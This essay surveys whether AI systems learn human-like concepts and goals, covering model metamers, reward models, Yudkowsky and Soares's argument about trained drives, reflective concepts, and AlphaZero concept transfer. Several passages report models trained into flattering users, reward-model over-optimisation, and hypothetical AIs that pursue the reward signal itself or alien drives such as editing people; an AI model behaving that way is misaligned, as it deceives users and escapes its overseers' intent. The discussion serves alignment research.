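Networks also differ from people in what they ignore. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made pairs of inputs that a network can't tell apart. They recorded how one layer of a network responded to a natural image, then started from random noise and adjusted it until the layer responded in almost the same way. They called the result a model metamer. Every later layer then also responds similarly to both images, so the network gives them the same label. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object.

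Given 16 categories to choose from, people recognised metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance for the last layers, where many metamers look like static. The same happened with spoken words in networks trained on speech, with networks that had learned without labels, and with networks trained on much larger collections of images. Three of the first five image networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a test of how well networks predict brain activity. Networks can therefore resemble the brain in their activity, which Huh and colleagues cite as evidence of convergence, and still differ greatly from people in which pictures they treat as equivalent.

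One possible explanation was texture bias. Standard image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, and may label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. But when Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on pictures that made texture unreliable, the metamers were just as hard to recognise. Adversarial training made them considerably easier to recognise, although people still recognised metamers from late layers less often than natural images.

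Most other networks couldn't recognise the late metamers either. The metamers that were easier for people were also easier for other networks. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. So these results show a lack of convergence among networks, whereas networks did converge on the non-robust features, which people don't use.

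People might have such blind spots too. Nobody can make metamers for an individual brain, because that would require access to its internal responses. Feather and colleagues think idiosyncratic blind spots are avoidable, since several changes to the models' training and design reduced them.

In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to make one picture that was a metamer for several networks at once, meaning that each network would respond to it much as it did to an original image. They switched to a different network every ten steps, expecting this to remove each network's peculiarities and keep what the networks had in common. This worked for convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across an image. A metamer matched to a late layer of a single network was unrecognisable, but one made from four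 networks usually showed the right object.

The joint metamers of four transformers, a newer design that most language models also use, looked neither natural nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that still scored poorly on recognisability. Lukas and colleagues used other networks as judges instead of people. This is reasonable because networks' judgements closely matched people's in the earlier study, but it makes the result less certain.

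The success with convolutional networks is compatible with the experiments on non-robust features. It suggests that the features those networks share include the ones people use, while the earlier experiments show that the networks also share others. All of these networks are image classifiers designed before 2023 and are much smaller than current models that handle both text and images. These experiments don't settle how much the current models depend on features people can't perceive.

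### When a learned score sets the target

Developers of language models often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. The reward model is a kind of classifier, so it may use any cue that correlated with preferred answers in its training data. Slight differences in rhythm, punctuation and word choice could together predict people's preferences better than the reasons people give. A language model trained hard enough on the score would be in the same position as the agent that makes its own cat pictures.

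The more strongly training optimises for the reward model's score, the stranger the answers become. Picking the highest-scoring of a few ordinary answers will usually produce a good one, as with picking the best of 1,000 cat pictures. Longer training can produce answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Developers usually limit how far this training moves the model from its earlier way of writing, which keeps the answers more ordinary but doesn't correct the score. Feather and colleagues tried a comparable restriction on images by requiring their metamers to be smooth. People recognised more of these metamers, but still fewer than those from adversarially trained networks.

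Text is also harder to alter invisibly than an image, because a word can't change by a hundredth the way a pixel can. People can therefore see what is different about a high-scoring answer, though they may not see why it scores well.

The best-known result of training on people's approval is flattery. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training often rewarded language models for flattering users. They say the models seem to have ended up with a basic impulse to flatter, which goes badly wrong when a user is at risk of psychosis. Flattery is a human concept, and users noticed it, which is some evidence that feedback pushes models towards features people can describe. But it is also the kind of failure people would be most likely to report, since a user can complain about flattery but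 not about a pattern of commas that has no effect on them.

### Drives with bizarre ideal objects

Yudkowsky and Soares treat flattery as one case of a general process, which they illustrate mainly with squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts were more likely to survive the winter, so natural selection produced squirrels with an urge to hide nuts. In principle, it could have produced squirrels that wanted to pass on their genes and hid nuts as part of a plan. But that would have required a brain with concepts such as winter and reproduction, and squirrels' ancestors had to survive before such a brain could evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights during training, similarly strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at that moment.

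Drives acquired this way can fail to produce the benefits they once did. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had made silent. People like sweet things because sweetness used to indicate nourishment, but now that we can manufacture food, the foods that most excite our taste buds are unhealthy. An observer who knew only that evolution had "trained" our ancestors to reproduce would have struggled to predict this.

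Yudkowsky and Soares add that many different drives can produce good behaviour in training. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have come to like smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from the owner, or bright colours, and most likely it has many such preferences. All of them lead to a red barn as long as the AI can do little except paint. A much more capable AI could pursue each of them in other ways, such as by producing bright colours without painting barns.

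They therefore aren't reassured if some of an AI's drives resemble human ones, because an AI with the power to choose would pick the outcome that best satisfies all its drives. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI with almost every human value except a taste for novelty, which would repeat the same "best" day forever. They also imagine one that wants to preserve humanity but edits people to suit its other preferences, as people might edit parasites out of nature.

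This is a convincing argument that training can miss its target by a long way, but a weaker one that the result would be alien in the sense of having no short description. Smooth movements, bright colours and an endlessly repeated day are all easy to describe. Examples in a book have to be easy to describe, though, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that they expect reality to be much weirder than their examples. The number of drives might make it weirder, since a combination of many simple preferences can be alien.

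The comparison with evolution shows that a drive can attach to the cue by which an animal detects something, and that the animal may keep following the cue after the thing itself is gone. But sweetness and the sound of water are simple sensory cues, so the comparison also doesn't establish that an AI's individual drives would concern features people can't perceive. Image networks, however, do use some cues that people can't perceive.

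### Do concepts become clearer as models improve?

Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, offers a more hopeful account of why networks have strange features. He drew a curve of how easy a model's concepts are to understand as the model becomes stronger. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. The curve then falls, because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need properly and use confused ones instead. It rises again as models approach human ability and can represent the concepts people use. Beyond that, it falls as models acquire concepts people don't have.

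On this view, texture bias and adversarial examples are symptoms of a middle stage. Some evidence supports this. In one image network, researchers found a single neuron that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs, possibly because the network had more features to represent than neurons. In CLIP, an OpenAI network that connects images with text, they found a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider", which is much closer to how a person groups these things. Texture bias might also lessen in networks that learn from video, since a moving animal keeps its shape while its surface changes with the light.

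*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) also fits the rising part of the curve. But a network could arrange ordinary sights and sounds as people do and still classify static as a cat. The metamer experiments test this more directly, and their results don't favour the curve. Metamers from networks trained on larger datasets were just as hard to recognise. Networks that coped better with unusual images, such as line drawings, didn't have more recognisable metamers either. In the 2025 experiments, the newer transformers did worse than the older convolutional networks. So the evidence supports the curve for how networks represent a typical spider, but much less for exactly which things they would classify as spiders.

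Non-robust features raise a different difficulty, because a stronger learner would find more of them and depend on them more. In the invented example, a learner that used the faint features was right 99.87% of the time, and one that used only the ears was right 95% of the time. Young children are weaker learners than adults and make plenty of mistakes, but a toddler who calls a cow a dog isn't reacting to a change in the picture too small for adults to see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people will have to build human assumptions into training to get networks that are both robust and understandable.

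More varied experience might lead a system to rely more on features people perceive. Invisible texture is reliable only while the camera, lighting and file format stay much the same. Ears are more useful to a system that has to recognise cats in video, in the dark and in drawings. Olah's curve seems more likely to hold for systems trained in conditions varied enough to make faint features unreliable than for a narrow reward model whose data all come from one source.

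In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith notes that image models can be reliable enough for real use even though they classify images in ways people don't. He suggests that AIs with alien motives might also be reliable enough.

### Recognising something and wanting it

None of these experiments involved a system with a goal, and a feature that helps a network recognise cats isn't necessarily something it would pursue as a goal. The 900 faint features in the example are evidence that a cat is there. Once we know that the picture shows a cat, knowing half of the features doesn't help us predict the other half, and we can identify the animal from either half alone about 98% of the time. "Cat" is therefore close to a natural latent over the two halves, but the exact sum of the features isn't, because each half adds noise that can't be inferred from the other. A system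 with a good model of the pictures has to represent something that very nearly determines whether there is a cat, and it has much less reason to keep track of the sum.

Planning is another reason to expect goals about the cat rather than the grain of its photograph. An agent that wants to achieve something next week has to predict which actions will achieve it. It can predict that a fed cat will still be there, but not the grain of a future photograph taken with an unknown camera. For the reasons Wentworth gives, the agent's model of the world will mostly contain things that persist, and a goal is easier to pursue if it concerns one of them.

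An agent's behavior also depends on how it evaluates plans, though. It might have an excellent concept of cats and still choose among plans using a learned score, as a chess program chooses moves by scoring positions. If that score depends on 900 faint features of the predicted outcome, a thorough search for the best plan will find the outcomes where the score is most mistaken, much as an attacker would. An agent would run into this problem less often if it stopped at the first acceptable plan, as a person who wants a cat usually stops looking after getting one.

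The animal examples suggest that it also matters whether concepts or drives come first. Beavers and our ancestors acquired their drives before they had any concept of flooding or nutrition, so those drives could attach only to sensory cues. As Carlsmith points out, a language model has such concepts before anyone rewards it, but a robot trained from the start on camera images and a numerical reward would be in much the same position as the beaver.

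## Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

Whether a proof is easy to understand depends on who is reading it, unlike whether an animal is a cat. A concept is reflective if its boundary depends in this way on the workings of the mind that holds it. Yudkowsky expects an AI's reflective concepts to differ most from ours, and he thinks human values are reflective.

### Yudkowsky's graded prediction

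In his 2024 reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects human and AI concepts to overlap noticeably when they are purely predictive, such as "electron", less when they are about possible actions, and least when they are reflective. Concepts about possible actions, such as "climbable" and "within reach", describe a ladder partly in terms of the body that uses it, and an AI may have no body or many.

One way to recognise a reflective concept is to keep the object the same, change the mind, and see whether the concept still applies. The same proof can be easy for a mathematician and hard for a child. A list in the discussion gave "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. One reader disputed the classification of "marriage". After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that a couple had never been married, while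 the reader would say that they had. But the two are applying different rules about ceremonies and records, and either could follow the other's rule without knowing anything about the other's brain.

### A mind with no notion of effort

Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. When people find a problem hard, they take longer, get tired and make more mistakes. These usually happen together, so one word covers them.

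Suppose instead that a mind applies seven methods to every problem, always for the same length of time. Each method either solves a given problem or fails, so there are 2^7 = 128 possible patterns. If people find a problem easy whenever the third method solves it, "easy" has a short translation. If the patterns that people find easy are scattered at random, the translation has to specify separately whether each of the 128 counts as easy. Yudkowsky allows for a short translation, because he thinks "easy to understand" may be general enough for the AI to have some counterpart.

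Unlike this imaginary mind, many current language models write more reasoning for some problems than for others. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) looked inside such models for two kinds of difficulty, how hard a problem is for students and how hard it is for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, with difficulty scores calculated from students' results, and measured how often each model solved each problem. They then trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's activations, using only the activations from before the model began its answer.

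The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 with human difficulty and 0.40–0.64 with the model's own success rate. Difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model also diverged as GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer. The correlation between its predicted difficulty and the students' scores fell from about 0.65 at its lowest reasoning setting to about 0.45 at its highest. It still wrote more reasoning for problems that people find hard, including ones it could reliably solve.

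This fits Yudkowsky's milder prediction, that an AI would draw the boundary of "easy" somewhere else, better than his suggestion that it might have no such concept. The probes may have relied partly on vocabulary, though, because a simple model that used only the words in each problem predicted human difficulty with a correlation of 0.72–0.74. GPT-OSS-20B also had only five attempts at each problem, so more problems would have tied at five out of five as it improved, which makes its success rate harder to predict.

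The human notion of difficulty seems to affect what models do. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found this notion in the activations of 60 models, more clearly in larger ones, and improved accuracy by steering models towards "easier". When they trained one small model further by reinforcement learning, the probe for human difficulty improved, while the probe for difficulty measured by models' performance got worse. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always replace a human concept with a machine one, at least early in training.

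### Why corrigibility and human values count as reflective

Yudkowsky calls both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective. His description of corrigibility begins with an AI that knows it is prone to errors and is building a second AI. The first AI asks how it would want the second to behave in case the first has made a mistake. The answer depends on which mistakes the first AI thinks it might make, and therefore on facts about its own mind.

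One commenter pointed out that much of what people want for its own sake is a state of their own minds, such as delight or freedom from pain. People also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that wanted to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would need to consider itself only if it was blue. The things people value, such as trees, are mostly not reflective in this sense, so the problem is with the values themselves.

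A year and a half later, Wentworth replied that he agreed an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally as people do, but had come to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky's way of identifying the behaviour depends on the AI's view of itself, but the behaviour might also have a description that doesn't. Wentworth suggested that corrigible behaviour may resemble how agents treat instrumental goals, which they pursue only as steps towards something else. For example, someone buying eggs for a cake won't wreck the kitchen to get them, and will stop if the cook decides to make soup. We can describe that pattern without mentioning the shopper's brain. A concept may therefore look reflective only because of how it was defined.

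### Understanding a concept without adopting it

Several replies to Yudkowsky argue that an AI would need reflective human concepts to predict people. One commenter expected it to represent human values explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The AI would also need to model what people say about their values, even when they behave differently, because people's beliefs about themselves influence what they do. Wentworth thought that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans.

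Current models do this imperfectly. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models misjudge which questions students find hard, and that larger models tend to agree with one another on the wrong answer. The models couldn't set aside what they knew to simulate a struggling student. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models from different families labelled the reasons for students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.755–0.781 with one another but only 0.524–0.597 with the labels people had settled on. They too often attributed mistakes to gaps in students' understanding of concepts. Models can therefore converge on a concept about human minds that isn't quite the one humans use.

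More capable models may close this gap, since errors about people make their predictions less accurate. But that would show only that an AI can understand human values, not that it shares them. The commenter who expected AIs to represent human values saw little reason for an AI's own values to resemble them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* goes a little further, arguing that concepts learned early are more likely to structure a system's motives. But that is a claim about how training works, and an AI's ability to predict people isn't enough to support it.

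Another reply came from a commenter who pointed out that human minds also differ, and asked why two random people wouldn't misunderstand each other's instructions in the same way if reflective concepts depend on the brain. The answer was that people have similar brains, so serious mismatches should be rare, perhaps limited to cases such as someone who doesn't experience suffering. The commenter concluded that the difference between people and AIs is one of degree, and asked how much difference is too much, but nobody in the discussion gave a measure. The comparison shows that minds can share a concept without being identical. But people's goals resemble one another partly because their brains do, so we can't infer much from the comparison about what an AI would want.

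A third reply was that we can restate a reflective concept as a fact about the speaker. "This proof is easy" becomes "Alice can follow this proof quickly and without mistakes", which anyone can check by timing and testing her. One commenter thought he could learn what an intelligent extraterrestrial finds easy, or considers ethical, without using his own ability to reflect on himself. An AI could learn about people in the same way. Again, this doesn't make its goals human, but people could also restate an AI's reflective concepts as facts about the AI.

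### Goals about an AI's own internals

An AI's goal might itself be reflective. For example, a high reward signal accompanies every success during training, so the AI's goal could become the signal rather than whatever earned it. The goal might also be to keep its computation low, or to increase some internal measure of how well its beliefs fit together. Whether people could state such a goal depends on which quantity it involves.

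The reward signal is the easiest case, because engineers wrote the program that calculates it. "Keep this number high" is a short statement, but it may be ambiguous. One commenter noted that we can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor, the whole room or the whole world to be at the right temperature. An AI might want a high number in a particular memory location, a high output from the program that calculates rewards, or the approval of human raters. Each goal is easy to state, but researchers would need to find out which one the AI has, because an AI that wanted a high number in memory might get it without pleasing anyone.

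Engineers can also measure how much computation a network uses, in arithmetic operations, electricity or time. The goal "use as little computation as possible" is brief and allows some predictions. An AI with this goal might avoid complicated tasks, or simplify its surroundings to make them easier to predict. To know which of two situations it would prefer, though, people would need to know which one required less computation from that particular network. Their own sense of what is easy would be a poor guide, but they could run the network on both and measure the computation used.

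An AI's sense of coherence is harder to describe because nobody designed it. If the AI finds its beliefs more coherent whenever it removes a contradiction, then "wants its beliefs to be consistent" describes the goal well. But its sense of coherence might also depend on thousands of accidental details of how the network stores information. In that case, "whatever this AI finds coherent" would be as useless for prediction as "whatever this network scores highest as a cat".

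The theorem about natural latents helps little here, because it covers concepts that show up in data people also have. An AI's internal quantities usually don't show up in such data unless they regularly affect its behaviour. However, researchers can record a network's activations, run it again on the same input, and change one part at a time, none of which they can easily do with a brain. The probes for success rate are a small example. Researchers defined difficulty relative to one network and estimated it from that network's activations, without finding the same problems difficult themselves. But Lugoloobi and colleagues already knew which quantity they wanted to predict and could measure it by letting the model attempt each problem. Someone looking for an unknown sense of coherence would have no such measurements to train a probe on.

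Asking the AI may not help much either. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models from four families how long each of 68 tasks would take them. Their estimates were typically four to seven times too long, with minutes predicted for tasks that took seconds. When asked afterwards how long a task had taken, they were wrong by about a factor of ten in either direction. The models seem to have applied to themselves what people write about human work.

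Newer systems distinguish somewhat between their own speed and a person's. In *AgentTime* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 estimated that a skilled human would take about four times as long as it would, and OpenAI's Sol estimated about three times as long. But on short tasks the agents claimed no speed advantage over people, and in their own runs they never mentioned being AI agents when they explained their estimates. If an AI's goal concerned some internal quantity, it might likewise describe the goal in familiar human terms that didn't fit.

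### Do all concepts depend on the observer?

Yudkowsky's prediction allows for some convergence on concepts like "electron". Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that even ordinary concepts depend on the observer, and that two systems share a concept almost entirely because they are similar. Harwood's objection is about the learner's senses, computational limits and goals, while the earlier objection about how to divide the world into variables was about the mathematics.

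A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. A system with plenty of memory might list what to do in every situation, and so never need to summarise. In Harwood's most important example, two systems with different goals play a game on a 6 × 6 board of black and white squares, where they can move a cursor and change the colour of the square beneath it. System A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the middle. If both have to use short programs, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B will form "rim" and "middle".

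The two pairs of concepts are unrelated. Each half of the board has 18 squares, 10 of them on the rim, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. The systems have the same sensors, environment and memory, but their different goals lead them to different concepts. Harwood concludes that if the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to systems that are alike in all four ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

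Wentworth replied in the comments that the systems do need similar environments, but not similar senses, constraints or goals. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they found both concepts useful once they became capable enough. He said it would count against his hypothesis if systems with different goals didn't converge, provided that their goals and environments rewarded general-purpose abilities and that the systems had acquired those abilities. He thought a narrow system may use only some of the natural concepts, but a system that avoids them has to do an enormous amount of computation or make mistakes.

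Neither player in Harwood's game needs general-purpose abilities, so the game doesn't refute this version. But when Harwood asked whether an agent that wanted particular atoms in exact positions would still use natural concepts to achieve this, Wentworth agreed that it would. So an AI could plan with concepts much like ours while pursuing a goal that can't be stated briefly in them. Even if Wentworth is right about how capable systems model the world, we would need a separate reason to expect their goals to concern the same concepts.

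Harwood suggests supplying that reason by proving that an agent can't achieve a goal better than chance unless the goal is about natural concepts. Agents with other goals could exist, but they would fail. This can't be true in general, because an agent could produce any of the 2^36 (about 69 billion) colourings of Harwood's board by changing at most 36 squares, even though most of them have no short description. The idea is more plausible for goals about large or distant things, where an agent can't control every detail and random disturbances would soon undo its work.

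Another commenter imagined A and B playing on the same board. A then has to learn about the rim and the middle to predict what B will do. Likewise, an AI that lives among people has reason to learn their concepts, and they have reason to learn the AI's. People could easily learn B's goal, because they could also use "white rim, black middle" to predict what B would do on a larger board. If B wanted an arbitrary colouring, they could memorise its 36 squares but couldn't predict what B would do with any additional squares.

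### Evidence from animals and cultures

Honeybees dance to tell other bees where to find flowers. Harwood points out that people don't naturally share the bees' concepts, and that researchers took years to understand the dances. A commenter replied that people could understand them because they already had concepts such as location and food. The bees' categories might depend on bees, since bees may switch dances according to the effort of the flight rather than the distance. If so, people learned a category based partly on another animal's effort. This supports the view that people can learn foreign concepts, but not that everyone forms them by default.

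One commenter cited deaf-blind people who use Tadoma, a method of following speech by touching the speaker's face, as evidence that people with very different senses can use the same concepts as everyone else. However, these deaf-blind people had human brains and were taught by people who already had the concepts. Their case shows that concepts can pass between people with different senses, but not that such people would arrive at the same concepts independently.

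In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) develop the observer-based view into an alternative to Huh and colleagues' Platonic one. "Umwelt" is a biological term for the world as a particular organism perceives it, which depends on its senses, its body and what matters to it. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red, and Bogong moths have neurons that help them steer by the stars. Bosch and colleagues argue that systems share representations where their needs and circumstances overlap, and that the differences between their representations are systematic and useful. If all good learners were approaching one best representation, those differences should mostly be errors.

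Bosch and colleagues don't rule out universal concepts. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different information, but an animal can use any of them to detect a solid object in its way. But they doubt that more brain capacity and data would give a bee human representations, because its other circumstances would still differ from ours.

The evidence from bees and moths counts strongly against the idea that any successful learner will form human concepts. It counts less against Wentworth's claim, which is about systems with general abilities, because bees and moths are specialists. Humans are the only species that clearly has such abilities, and they learned about ultraviolet light and echolocation without being able to sense either directly, but one species is a small sample.

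People in all cultures have general abilities, but Bosch and colleagues note that people from different cultures can experience different visual illusions, and that languages divide up meanings differently. The psychologist Richard Nisbett suggested that a sharp Western distinction between humans and animals made evolution harder to accept in the West than in the East. If brains of the same design can form such different categories, we should expect larger differences between people and machines. This counts against the view that every phenomenon has one natural concept.

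Some of these differences are only in convention. As one of Harwood's readers pointed out, cultures have measured length in metres, yards and cubits, but all have the concept of distance and would agree that trees are taller than grass. Others go deeper, as with the Polynesian navigators' imaginary islands, but with enough effort outsiders can usually learn the unfamiliar concept. This fits the more modest, "useful" version of the hypothesis. But we can't infer from cultural differences how often people could learn an unfamiliar concept in an AI's goal, because everyone who has learned another culture's concepts had a brain much like those of the people who invented them.

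## Concepts more advanced than human ones

A concept can be natural even if nobody has thought of it yet. Entropy would have been useful to an ancient Greek engineer, but no ancient Greek had the concept. If an AI discovered such a concept and formed a goal about it, people couldn't state the goal until they learned the concept, and they might not be able to learn it.

### Learnable, oversized and unusable concepts

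Wentworth expects humans to be able to learn most of an AI's unfamiliar concepts. He thinks islanders who had never seen snow would immediately recognise it as a distinct thing if someone took them somewhere snowy. He expects an AI's new concepts to be like this, at least until AIs run on huge hardware and can use concepts too large to fit in a human brain.

People already work with some concepts that are too large for a human mind. Trees of one species have similar DNA, so a summary of what their sequences have in common helps predict the DNA of distant trees, and by Wentworth's definition it can be a natural abstraction. Biologists can talk about that summary and study its properties even though nobody could hold it in mind. Wentworth concludes that people can refer unambiguously to a concept without working out its contents. A goal of filling the world with oak DNA would therefore be easy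 to state, and a laboratory could check whether a sample was oak DNA. A concept this large that existed only inside an AI would be harder to deal with, because people might have to run the AI to find out whether the concept applied to something.

Some concepts might be impossible for people to use however well they are taught, just as a dog can't learn what a prime number is. Nobody can give an example of such a concept, because a person who could explain it would show that people can use it. There may be none, since a person with enough time and paper can carry out any calculation that a computer can. But a network with a trillion weights may need about a trillion multiplications to produce one word. Doing them by hand at one per second would take about 32,000 years and wouldn't make the result any easier to understand. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our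 Existing Vocabulary*, make a similar point about the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all the connections in its nervous system, but the map isn't enough to understand the worm.

The history of science seems to support Wentworth's optimism, but people invented all the concepts that others later learned, so it has the same weakness as the evidence from other cultures. Concepts that a machine found without human help would be better evidence.

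### Perceptual, theoretical and specialised concepts

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* argues that some kinds of concept are much more likely than others to diverge from human ones. Perceptual concepts, such as "chair", "round" and "this person", are unlikely to become more alien as a system improves, provided it can already apply them reliably. A more advanced system may have no better way to recognise dogs, for example, than by the features people use. The experiments on non-robust features count against this, at least for still photographs, although a system that used strange features would still be recognising dogs.

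An AI's theoretical concepts, which describe the basic structure of reality, are very likely to diverge from human ones. People have replaced their concepts of fundamental physics since the time of the ancient Greeks, but not their concept of a dog. An AI that improved on today's physics would probably replace them again, and could then be as hard to understand as a modern physicist who arrived in the year 500 with a bag of electronics. New concepts can require more computation. For example, predicting a cannonball's path takes far more work with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics. But advanced mathematics can also make a hard problem easy, so human concepts don't always require less computation. Concepts more advanced than human ones correspond to the part of Olah's curve where a model becomes harder to understand again.

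A specialised concept, such as "pawn", is invented for a particular activity. Any piece of wood can be a pawn if the players agree to move it in a certain way, and nobody would think of the concept without the game. The essay predicts that an AI will invent many such concepts for activities that people haven't thought about.

An AI's goal is more likely to be expressible if it is about something perceptual. Most of what people want is perceptual, or at least familiar, such as food, company or a house. A language model's training text is largely about the same things. Specialised concepts also tend to serve a purpose that existed before them, and we can often state that purpose without using them. For example, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It plays in ways that puzzle experts, but a beginner can understand that it plays to win.

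However, people sometimes come to want something for its own sake after first valuing it as a means. Money is a specialised concept, yet some people pursue it long after they have any use for more. Training could similarly make an AI want a means for its own sake, as natural selection did with squirrels and hiding nuts. The risk seems greatest for an AI that learns science or engineering by trial and error, because many of the intermediate steps that earn it rewards may have no everyday name.

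### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, so it is a useful test of convergence without shared training data. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the model's activations. But people invented the rules of chess, and predicting a concept from the activations doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses it.

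Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a position and another that it had considered and rated lower. Let z⁺(t) be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) its activations after t moves of the other. The researchers looked for a vector v such that

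v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

Such a vector may represent something AlphaZero is trying to increase, like the activity of its pieces, or, if the inequality is reversed, something it is trying to avoid. The researchers compared the preferred line with several worse ones and favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to make it more likely that each vector represented a single idea. They then searched for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities, which could serve as examples of the concept.

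A vector can satisfy these inequalities by accident, so they tested whether each candidate was teachable. They trained another network, which hadn't learned the concept, on some of the examples and checked whether it got better at similar positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

Next they tested for novelty by comparing the activations that AlphaZero's games produced in its network with those that grandmasters' games produced. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games. A concept counted as novel if it contained information found only in AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original ones. It can't distinguish an idea that grandmasters have never had from one that they know and choose not to play.

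Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each attempted some puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
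| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three stages. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the players improved by five, three, two and one puzzles, raising their combined score from 13 out of 52 to 24. If teaching made no difference and the puzzles were equally hard, a gain this large would happen by luck only a few per cent of the time.

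But the researchers taught all four players, so there was no comparison group that just got more practice. The players may have learned something general, such as to distrust the obvious attacking move when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says only that the results "suggest an improvement".

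In one of the puzzles, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes a long time and lets Black improve its position, but it's the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say it's difficult to label such concepts without oversimplifying them. Their rough label for this one is dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board. Few players could find the queen's retreat from that description alone, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples.

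The study is modest evidence for Wentworth's claim, because a machine found these concepts without human games and people seem to have learned something about them. It doesn't show what proportion of a machine's concepts people could learn, because the researchers kept only the teachable ones. The 97.6% that failed may have been meaningless vectors, or some may have been real concepts that another network couldn't learn from the examples it was given. Many of the concepts they kept also combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, which should make them easier to learn than something entirely new. The method also can't find concepts that AlphaZero doesn't store as a direction in its activations.

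Even after being taught, the grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move about half the time. Matching it half the time is impressive, since a position may allow dozens of legal moves. But if people understood the concept behind an AI's goal only this well, they would often be wrong about what the AI would do.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think people will need new words for the concepts machines learn. They accept that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept, but a long description is hard to use in a sentence. Their example is having to describe a house every time you want to mention one. They also think that calling a machine's concept by a familiar name, like "sentiment", encourages people to assume it matches the human one.

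Hewitt and colleagues' method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they train only the new word's list, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The training data are prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever makes the model favour the preferred responses.

In two of their three tests, they taught Google's model Gemma a human concept:

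- **Length.** When they asked for answers of at least several hundred words, Gemma never complied on the test prompts. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word, it complied much more often.
- **Diversity.** They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right answer, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With a new word for variety, Gemma did much better.

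The third test went in the other direction, from machine to human. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a word to steer it towards the highest-rated answer over the lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma rated the answers to the two kinds of request 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. The difference is small, but Gemma gives most answers a 4.

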